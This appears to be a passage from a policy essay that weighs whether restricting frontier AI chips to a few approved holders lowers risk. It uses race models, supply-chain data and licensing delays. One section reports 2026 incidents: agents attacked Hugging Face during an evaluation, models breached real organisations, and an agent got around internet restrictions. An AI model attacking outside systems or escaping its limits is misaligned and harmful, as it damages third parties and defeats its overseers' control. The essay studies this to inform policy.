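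Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of *N* agents estimates *V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent holds back from a harmful action with probability *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* agents acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. This has the same form as the holder formula, with each agent's probability of mistakenly acting, 1 − *F*(−*V*), in place of each holder's probability of an accident.

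If agents' estimates of an action's value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 58% with five agents and nearly 100% with fifty. If the action is much worse, with a value of −3, the chance is 0.7% with five agents and 6.5% with fifty. A short list of holders therefore helps a lot when the harm is fairly obvious, but when the harm is hard to judge, even five holders are too many to rely on each one's restraint.

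The argument reverses when the action is good, because fewer holders means fewer people who can raise the alarm. A developer might find a serious flaw in a model that many hospitals use, and the developer's rivals might prefer to keep quiet about it. If the value of publishing a warning is 0.25, one agent would publish it 60% of the time, but with five agents the chance that at least one does is 99%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people have done many valuable things in history despite their peers' disapproval, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War.

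They also consider cases in which any one agent can block a good action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The same mathematics applies. Restricting access to chips creates such cases if a project needs consent from a licensing office, a chip supplier and a data centre. If each independently refuses a worthwhile project 16% of the time, at least one of them will refuse about 40% of the time. So a restriction that leaves fewer parties able to do harm alone may also give more parties the power to stop something useful.

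The curse also assumes that agents naively follow their own judgement. A more thoughtful developer would reason that its decision to publish matters only if all the others have held back, and that they may have had good reasons. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, works out what happens if everyone reasons like this. It assumes that each agent's impression of whether publishing would be good is right with a known probability. In equilibrium, an agent with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, and less often when there are more agents.

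If agents' impressions are right 75% of the time, and they worry equally about publishing wrongly and staying silent wrongly, the post's formulas put the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper at about 43% with five agents and 42% with fifty, provided the agents allow for the curse. If they followed their impressions naively, the chance would be 76% with five and almost 100% with fifty. Cutting the number of holders therefore barely changes the risk if they already allow for the curse. A majority vote among fifty people lowers it much more, because their errors tend to cancel out.

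Real AI companies are probably somewhere between naive and rational, and they also stand to make money from going ahead. A short list of approved companies might help most by making a vote possible. Five companies can agree to publish certain models only if three of them think it safe, but a vote like this would be much harder to arrange among fifty.

### Races among those who remain

The probability *p* may depend on the number of holders, because companies that compete to be first have less time for safety. In most economic models of such races, more competitors increase the risk, but the exceptions are important for chip policy.

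Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Skipping all precautions therefore helps a team as much as one extra point of capability. The winner usually depends on capability if *μ* is 5, but on how much safety each team gives up if *μ* is well below 1. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

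When no team knows even its own capability, the risk in equilibrium (where no team gains by changing its safety level alone) is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five, as supporters of a short list would expect. An extra team lowers every team's chance of winning, so each loses less by making its own possible victory more dangerous.

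If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the result can reverse. For an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give:

| Importance of capability | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1 | 56% | 72% |
| *μ* = 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

In this version only weak teams take risks, since a strong team expects to win anyway. The best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two, so a government that cut the number of teams from five to two could more than double the risk if talent mattered much more than corner-cutting for winning. But the risk is small under those conditions, and when it is large, having fewer teams reduces it.

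The risk also depends on how much the teams know about one another. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 3, the risk is 40% if nobody knows any capabilities, 50% if each team knows its own and 54% if everyone knows everything. A leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This seems to be a reason not to let inspectors publish how far each approved developer has got, but it applies to a one-off race without rules. Openness is useful once there is an agreement to enforce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down together. In that model, the longer a company can hide its internal progress, the further ahead it can get before its rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

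The effect of a restriction also depends on what happens to the compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most tasks. It finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. This is the best theoretical support for concentrating a given stock of chips. But the paper also finds that giving each company more resources raises the risk on one side of a critical number of companies and lowers it on the other, so a government would have to know which side applied.

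The model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) can be used to compare reducing the number of laboratories with other ways of lowering the risk. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of a commercial prize, but any catastrophe ruins all the laboratories, so each one bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at 75% when three laboratories race, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than from data.

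| Arrangement in Gan's model | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three racing, each with 25% of compute on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Three under a common rule that delays them by up to 12 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

Removing one of three laboratories lowers risk about as much as making all three spend five times as much of their compute on safety. Laboratories respond to extra safety work by racing faster, which offsets part of its benefit. A common rule that delays all three by a year lowers risk more than either measure. A promise by one laboratory to slow down does little because its rivals slow down by less than it does.

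The absolute numbers mean little because the 75% is an assumption. Their order is more informative, but Gan also assumes that when one laboratory disappears, the others keep the same amount of compute. If an access restriction gave that laboratory's chips to the others, it would probably do worse than the 53% suggests.

Having fewer holders could still make a common rule easier to agree on. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 were Nvidia and all five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates. But the accord commits them only to layers of safety controls and audits. It includes no penalties or limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model.

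### Dearer compute and safety spending

Access restrictions also change prices. An excluded company must pay more for compute, if it can get any, while an approved one may pay less because fewer buyers compete for the same chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such changes affect safety. Two developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines who is likely to win, and safety determines how likely a disaster is.

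The result depends on how strongly safety improves with the compute spent on it (α), how strongly performance improves with the compute spent on it (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer doubles its compute for both purposes. The odds against a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power of α − θβ. If θ is 2, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, because the added performance creates more risk than the added safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 10.7 to 1. Cheaper compute therefore reduces safety if systems become much harder to make safe as they grow more powerful, and improves it otherwise. Nobody knows which will be true of the next generation of models. People who worry most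 about powerful AI tend to believe that θ is high, so they should also worry about a restriction that gives approved developers cheaper chips.

The model contains one strong argument for concentration. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that its rival can no longer compete, the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, so does the risk of disaster. A moderate advantage can raise the risk, because the other developer stays in the race and skimps on safety to keep up. In one set of simulations, one developer was twice as productive as the other and the government could halve the price of compute for either or both. When θ was high, the government did best by subsidising neither.

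This does not fit current restrictions well, because under them five or more large American developers have good access to chips and compete with one another. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. But a monopolist who earned more from a better model, or wanted it sooner, would still have a reason to hurry.

Jensen and colleagues also model officials favouring the more careful developer. This reliably helps only if that developer is far more careful than its rival and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Helping a slightly more careful developer may do harm, because the careless one responds by taking more risks. These results come from solving the model at many selected values, not from a general proof, but they suggest that being somewhat safer than the competition is too low a standard for deciding who may have the chips.

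### Are approved holders safer?

In 2026 two of the leading developers disclosed serious failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

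At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

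None of this was a disaster on the scale the formulas describe. But both companies are American and can have chips delivered to Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, and neither kept its agents inside the limits it had set. In the Hugging Face case, the holder's own supervision had failed for about a week, and the victim raised the alarm before the developer knew it was responsible.

The large developers also deserve some credit for disclosing the failures, admitting outside investigators and stopping valuable work, which a small company close to bankruptcy might not have done. We cannot know how many similar incidents happened at companies with weaker monitoring, because those companies may not have noticed them. Judging developers by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore make the most attentive ones look the most dangerous.

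A longer record would not settle the matter quickly either. If each of five holders had a 1% yearly risk of disaster, the chance of three years without one would be 86%. At 10% each, it would still be 21%. Three years without a disaster would therefore favour the lower figure by about four to one, which is some evidence but far from proof. Lesser failures are the best evidence available, and those of 2026 suggest that the risk per holder grows as models become more capable. They do not show whether it grows more slowly than the holder's compute, as it must for a short list of holders to lower the overall risk.

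A government could raise the standard by making access to chips depend on how well a developer contains its agents and how soon it detects a failure. The American rules keep out customers from hostile states but don't set these conditions, so there is otherwise little reason to expect them to select the safer developers.

### How long exclusion lasts

Restricting chips to approved parties works only while the excluded parties need those chips. Sastry and colleagues note that each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement fell to a third each year, for example, a model that took 758 H100s about 380 days to train would take the same chips about 42 days two years later. Uranium is different because the amount needed to build the same bomb doesn't fall by two-thirds every year.

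The most capable models will still need enormous amounts of compute, because leading developers use better algorithms to get further ahead. A restriction can therefore keep someone away from the frontier for a long time, but it can only delay them from reaching any fixed level of capability. If the danger comes from being ahead, as in a military contest, keeping them behind may be enough. If it comes from a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, the restriction gives others time to prepare defences, and its value depends on how good those defences are.

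Some dangerous capabilities may not need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The same 758 H100s could perform that many operations in under four days. American officials recognised the problem in 2023, when an executive order set the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

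Open-weight models shorten the delay further because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A single copy of a large model can run on a few dozen chips, which no satellite or licensing office would detect. The developer's safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. Researchers removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and about $200.

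The four-month gap is in general performance, and a particular dangerous skill may appear in open models sooner or later than that. A chip restriction could also lengthen the gap, because developers of open models need frontier chips for training too. It would still limit how many copies of a model an excluded party could run, so a criminal group with thirty chips might have one very capable assistant but not ten thousand.

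Openness may even slow the race. If every laboratory in Gan's model immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But this is an ideal case. Publishing weights reveals less than publishing all findings, even a few months' delay in publishing gives the leader a reason to race, and foreign competitors and criminals can also read the results.

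The holder formula must therefore also include the excluded parties. Suppose five approved holders cut their yearly risk to 4.3% each, or 20% in total. If ten excluded parties kept working with open models or other chips, at a yearly risk of 1% each, the total would rise to 27%. The restriction would still be worthwhile compared with the original 39%, but it would lose more than a third of its benefit.

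### A separate Chinese supply chain

China, the largest excluded party, can also make its own chips. Huawei already designs AI chips and does not rely mainly on TSMC. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that cutting off Chinese buyers would give them more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, and to use larger numbers of weaker chips in the meantime. They expected building that supply chain to be extremely difficult. If China succeeds, the United States loses the means of control the policy depends on.

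A second supply chain would add some resilience, mainly for China and countries that buy from both sides. If an earthquake or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, factories in mainland China that did not depend on it could keep supplying their customers. Most other buyers would benefit little at first unless they had prepared to switch. A German hospital, for example, could not quickly move to Chinese chips, because its software would need adapting and its government might forbid it.

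The chain would also add to the race. Chinese developers would no longer need American chips, so conditions attached to those chips, such as safety audits, would not apply to them. A company that is behind may be especially dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and they took more risks when they were losing. Restrictions that leave Chinese developers slightly behind, with their own chips and a grievance, would put them in a similar position.

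If a restriction increases enmity among the remaining teams, this could cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that don't know their own capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With *μ* at 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 produce a risk of 60%. If a restriction removes two teams but doubles the enmity among the other three, the risk rises to 67%.

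China would probably want its own chips even without the restrictions, for the same reasons that the United States wants factories outside Taiwan, and controls on advanced equipment can delay China's production. The restrictions are therefore responsible only for the extra speed and hostility they cause. The harm would also be smaller if both governments accepted a common limit on how fast or how far their developers may go, because the second supply chain would then provide a reserve without giving anyone as much reason to race. Such a limit would be harder to verify with two supply chains than with one, since neither side could rely on the other's sales records to know how many chips the other had.

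## What happens when a chip supplier or a licence fails

One company does most or all of the work at several steps of the frontier chip supply chain, which makes it hard for China to build a second one. Everyone who holds frontier chips depends on those companies, however many holders there are. An access restriction does not create this dependence, but it adds a step to the chain because somebody must also give permission.

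### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmaking begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines for it. *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) puts ASML's share at 100% of EUV shipments and 90% of shipments of the most advanced older machines. An EUV machine costs $150–400 million and has more than 100,000 parts. The Netherlands has kept these machines out of China since 2019, and seven years later no Chinese company can match them, so replacing ASML would probably take most of a decade. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses older machines that expose the same layer several times. Its most advanced process using them costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's,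 and as few as 20% of the chips may work.

A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, then turns the wafers into processors. TSMC had 69.9% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4% a year earlier, according to Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 its share was 75%, against about 6.4% for Samsung, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). Samsung's foundry business would have to grow almost twelvefold to replace TSMC. Since these figures include simple chips for cars and household goods, TSMC's share of frontier chips must be higher. A new factory takes years to reach mass production. TSMC has finished building its second plant in Arizona and is installing machines, but it plans to start mass production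 there only in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* (2026).

Frontier chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor that feed it data. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). In this market, a rival can replace part of the leader's output within a few months. But the same three companies had 88% of the whole market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), so a buyer who finds all three sold out has almost no other supplier.

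Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this work too, so a halt there would interrupt both chipmaking and packaging. Atradius' *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 80%. AMD and Google already offer alternatives, and customers might adapt their software in months, but both companies would need more capacity at TSMC.

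Raw materials can be just as concentrated. According to the Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry*, the United States gets at least half of its imports from a single country for 30 of the 69 kinds of goods used in the first stage of chipmaking, but for none of the 15 kinds of finished product. Imports of early-stage goods are also 40% more volatile.

### Why the lights stay on

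If TSMC stopped making chips tomorrow, those already in data centres would keep running, so a hospital's AI service would work the next day as before. New chips would keep coming online for a while, because they take roughly one or two quarters to go from sale to operation. After that, AI computing capacity would not grow as planned.

The harm from a halt in deliveries depends on how fast demand grows. The table shows what share of demand the installed chips cannot meet by the end of the halt, assuming that supply matched demand when it began.

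| Deliveries stop for | Demand doubles each year | Demand triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 24% |
| 6 months | 29% | 42% |
| 12 months | 50% | 67% |

Broken chips make little difference. If 5% of them fail each year, the 42% figure rises to 44%. The bigger problem is rationing, because somebody has to decide which users get the chips.

Large developers can use their research chips as a reserve when supply fails. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so it could roughly double the capacity for its users by suspending that work. This would cover a six-month halt in new chip supply even if demand tripled each year. A small company that rents just enough chips to serve its customers has no such reserve, and the supplier of those chips may raise the price when the lease ends. Concentration helps here because a large holder can move chips from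 experiments to hospitals, but the hospitals depend on its decision to do so.

The helium shortage of 2026 tested the chip supply chain's reserves. Iranian strikes hit a Qatari gas complex at the end of February, and production there stopped on 2 March. This removed about 30% of the world's helium supply, and prices rose by 40–100%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines and have no good substitute. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan was even more exposed, with nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports coming from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

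Yet TSMC's shipments rose in the second quarter, and its sales grew by 12.1% from the previous quarter, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Inventories and other suppliers evidently made up the shortfall. By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). China had temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao interprets as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). Asian chipmakers now depended on US helium instead, and before the end of July Wang warned of the risk in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

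### One supplier or two

Splitting production between two suppliers does not change the expected loss. If one supplier makes all frontier chips and has a 2% chance of stopping in any year, the expected loss is 2% of output. If two independent suppliers each make half the chips and each have a 2% chance of stopping, the expected loss is 2% of each half, which is still 2% of total output.

If supply is split evenly between two companies, each with an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all supply falls from 2% to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02), or from once in 50 years to once in 2,500. The chance of losing at least some supply rises from 2% to 3.96%, because either company can fail. Splitting supply is better if a total stop is more than twice as bad as losing half, and it probably is, since the surviving supplier can still serve the most urgent orders.

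But both foundries buy their machines from ASML. If ASML failed, they could keep printing chips for a while with the machines they already have. The American Enterprise Institute says the older machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does itself. A long enough failure would therefore stop both foundries. The table shows what happens as more of each foundry's 2% risk comes from ASML.

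| Arrangement | Half of output lost | All output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | – | 2% |
| Two suppliers with nothing in common | 3.92% | 0.04% |
| Two suppliers, 0.1% chance that ASML stops both | 3.73% | 0.14% |
| Two suppliers, 0.5% chance that ASML stops both | 2.95% | 0.52% |
| Two suppliers, 1% chance that ASML stops both | 1.98% | 1.01% |

If the chance of a shared failure is 0.5%, the second supplier removes about three quarters of the risk of a total stop, but the remaining risk is thirteen times as high as it would be if the two suppliers had nothing in common. If the chance is 1%, half of the second supplier's benefit is lost, and the foundries' reliability in other respects hardly affects the risk of a total stop.

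The market is far from evenly split between two suppliers, and if one failed, the other may not have spare capacity. TSMC's most advanced lines were full in 2026. Access restrictions don't explain much of TSMC's dominance, since its share grew mainly because the whole world wanted AI chips and it made them best. The restrictions may even work slightly against TSMC by sending Chinese customers to SMIC. Lahiri notes that SMIC had record sales in the third quarter, partly because orders moved to it from foreign suppliers.

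### Small shocks, large shocks and long chains

Economists have studied how trouble spreads through networks, mostly networks of banks. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi model banks that owe one another money. In their model, dense connections make the system safer when losses are small, because many banks each absorb a little, but more fragile when losses exceed a certain size, because the damage spreads to every bank.

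Sharing chip factories can protect cloud companies from a small disruption but expose all of them to a large one. For example, four companies might each need 100 chips a month and be able to do without 10 before their customers notice, while four factories make 100 chips each. If each company has its own factory and one factory loses 30% of its output, one company is 30 chips short and its customers suffer. If each company instead buys 25 chips from every factory, all four are 7.5 chips short and no customers notice. But if one factory closes completely, the shared arrangement leaves all four companies 25 chips short and all their customers suffer, whereas with separate factories one company gets no chips and the other three are unaffected.

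Inventories and idle machines absorb chip shortages as capital absorbs a bank's losses, so that half of the model fits well. The debts fit less well, because a bank that cannot pay its creditors may ruin them, and they may ruin others. A cloud company with too few chips doesn't leave debts unpaid in this way, and the harm passes only down to its users.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc model production itself in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2022). Each product needs *m* different inputs, and a firm has *n* possible suppliers for each. A supplier delivers if it can produce, with probability *r*, and if the relationship works, with probability *x*. At least one of the *n* suppliers delivers with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ, and the firm needs all *m* inputs, so in a very long chain

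*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, this gives:

| Share of relationships that work | Share of firms that can produce |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 84% | 0% |

Production collapses when the reliability of supply relationships falls from 85% to 84%. Each failure makes firms at the next tier less reliable, and below the threshold nothing stops the decline. Elliott and colleagues also show that when firms choose how much to spend on reliable relationships, they can end up right at that threshold, where a small shock affecting all of them is enough to cause a collapse.

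Chips fit the model's assumption that every input is essential, since a processor without memory is useless, but not its assumption of an endless supply chain. With only five tiers, 87% of firms can still produce when 84% of supply relationships work, and 19% can when 70% work. That decline is steep, but managers would see it coming. The model also leaves out inventories, so it would have overstated the damage from the helium shortage. But it understates the risk for EUV machines, which have only one supplier, because it gives every input two.

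### Permission as a supply step

A chip that needs a licence can't be delivered without one, just as it can't be delivered without memory. But a foundry's failure reduces the world's supply of chips, while a missing licence usually sends the chips to another buyer. If Nvidia can't sell 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian operator, it can sell them to Microsoft. The Malaysian operator's customers still go without, and the approved parties own a slightly larger share of all chips.

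The licensing office can also fail by processing applications too slowly. In August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up...*, Reuters sources described the worst backlog of American export licences in more than 30 years. In 2023, officials took 38 days on average to process an application. By August 2025, vacancies and new limits on officials' contact with companies were delaying hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, as well as chipmaking equipment.

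A backlog of licence applications grows quickly. Suppose an office receives and decides 100 applications a week, then loses a fifth of its staff and can decide only 80. After half a year it has 520 undecided applications, which add six and a half weeks to every new applicant's wait, including buyers under no suspicion.

Export permission can take a long time even after a government has decided to grant it, as happened with Nvidia's H200. The United States opened the way to Chinese sales in January 2026. Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review* reports that in February the State Department was still pressing for tougher conditions and Chinese customers were holding back orders. By 11 May officials had approved 879,868 of the 3.44 million H200s and comparable AMD chips that companies had requested, but in July the head of BIS said there had been very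 few deliveries, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). China also contributed to the delay by blocking the imports at first. Chips for China must pass through a laboratory in the United States, and since January the United States has charged a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips imported for customers in other countries, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

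The November 2026 rule was a more sudden shock. BIS released it on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday. TSMC stopped some orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below, including decade-old technology, until the customers obtained American licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Samsung suspended deliveries too. Both companies also warned makers of consumer electronics, because the rule had removed the usual ways of showing that a chip was meant for a phone rather than AI. An industry insider expected officials to approve the phone chips but thought the process could cause long delays, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

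A Chinese designer that had divided its orders between TSMC and Samsung could therefore have lost both in the same week, because both suppliers were bound by the same legal document. Engineering could not have removed that shared dependence. The halt may also have spread beyond China. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held shipments to designers from other countries while it checked their compliance, which TSMC has not confirmed. According to Holland & Knight, designers in Israel faced immediate disruption unless they already had "approved" status. For those without it, the new rule had much the same effect as removal from a list.

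Unlike a foundry's failure, a licence failure can also cut off access to chips that are already running. A company that rents chips from a provider that needs a licence may lose its compute on the day the deadline passes, and its users would then lose the service, although the chips would remain available to others. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has already cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips because of the November rule, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

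Between August 2025 and November 2026, licensing interrupted deliveries at least three times, while TSMC's shipments kept rising through the worst raw-material shortage. Most of the affected buyers were Chinese, and a European hospital would hardly have noticed. The restriction was meant to keep compute from some of those buyers, but the backlog and the halt of phone chips served no purpose. Both came from licensing, the one step in the supply chain that exists only because of the restriction. Such an event makes many supply relationships less reliable at once, and in Elliott and colleagues' model, firms at the edge cannot survive that kind of shock.

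### Second sources, new factories and stockpiles

Memory is the best recent example of a second source that worked. In 2026, signal problems in SK hynix's newest generation of HBM and late customer approval delayed volume production to the third quarter. Samsung had been shipping the same generation since February. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% in the first quarter to 33% in the second. The broker Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as Kwon reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (2026). The estimate rests on regional export statistics. Nvidia had adjusted the production schedule of the processor that uses this memory, which may have eased the pressure. Still, the switch took only a quarter or two, because Samsung already had the factories and a finished product. Samsung is further behind in foundry work, and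 Counterpoint thinks it must first get more working chips out of each wafer on its newest process.

New factories cost more and take longer. TSMC has committed $265 billion to expanding in the United States, where it already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Governments in the United States, Japan, Germany and China contributed $5.1 billion in subsidies over the same period, about an eighth of that sum. A second plant in Japan is due to start mass production in 2028.

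Chip plants outside Taiwan, such as those in Arizona, would still supply some chips if an earthquake or a blockade closed the plants in Taiwan. They would help much less if ASML failed or if TSMC made the same mistake at all its plants. They would not help at all if the US government suddenly changed its licensing rules, because chips from Arizona need the same licences as chips from Taiwan.

Buyers can also sign long contracts, and many have. SK hynix has promised at least half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity to 14 large customers, and most new flash memory capacity will arrive in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). UDN's *北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that price caps in long-term contracts protect nearly half of all DRAM purchases. These contracts protect the buyers who hold them but don't increase the supply of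 memory, so they shift the shortage to buyers too small to get one.

Frontier chips are poorly suited to stockpiling, because an idle chip earns nothing and ages quickly. An owner who keeps 1,000 chips in reserve, when each could rent for $3 an hour, gives up about $26 million a year. If deliveries stop for six months in 2% of years, the reserve pays for itself only if rents rise to about $300 an hour during the stop, which no commercial owner would bet on. It is much cheaper to use the spare chips for work that can wait, such as experiments, and to agree in advance which users come first in a shortage. Helium and other inputs are cheaper to hold than finished chips, and stocks of them seem to have provided most of the protection in 2026.

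Huawei had a better reason to hoard, because it expected its supplies to end. It reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, most of them from wafers that TSMC had made and Huawei had imported before American sanctions took effect, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Chinese chipmakers also had about two years to stock up on lithography machines before the Netherlands tightened its controls in September 2024. In 2024 alone, they bought about 90 machines suitable for advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion.

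This makes it hard to decide how much warning a new restriction should give. Two years' notice lets a hospital's supplier find other chips, but it also lets the intended target stockpile the restricted ones. Three days' notice prevents stockpiling but also stops phone factories. BIS could let existing chip orders for phones and cars continue for, say, 90 days while applying the rule to data-centre chips immediately. It gave foreign data centres with Chinese tenants 90 days to obtain a licence, even though those tenants were the companies it was worried about.

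## What happens when shared data centres or chips fail

When chip deliveries stop, the chips already in data centres keep working. But a fault in a data centre or its management software can stop services within seconds, including services run by firms that have no contract with the data centre's owner. If access restrictions move customers from small operators to a few large approved ones, each fault at a large operator affects more people.

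### An empty record in Virginia

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage of more than fourteen hours because one record was empty. The record should have held the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time in Northern Virginia, one of the company's data-centre regions, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

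Three copies of a program keep such records up to date, so that if one fails, the others can carry on. That night one copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the list, a second copy had installed the newest list, which the late copy then replaced with its older one. The second copy then deleted old lists as usual, including the one now in use. This left no addresses, and engineers had to repair the record by hand because the programs could not. This collision could happen only because more than one copy was running.

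Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours because of problems that had built up in the meantime. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and needs the DynamoDB database to renew it every few minutes. Without the database, the leases ran out. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, but this took so long that renewals timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

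New virtual machines then had to wait for their network settings. A system that checks servers tested some machines before their settings arrived, found them faulty and took them out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The extra checks overloaded this system too, and it began to remove working capacity.

| Service | Period of trouble (Pacific time) | What customers noticed |
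|---|---|---|
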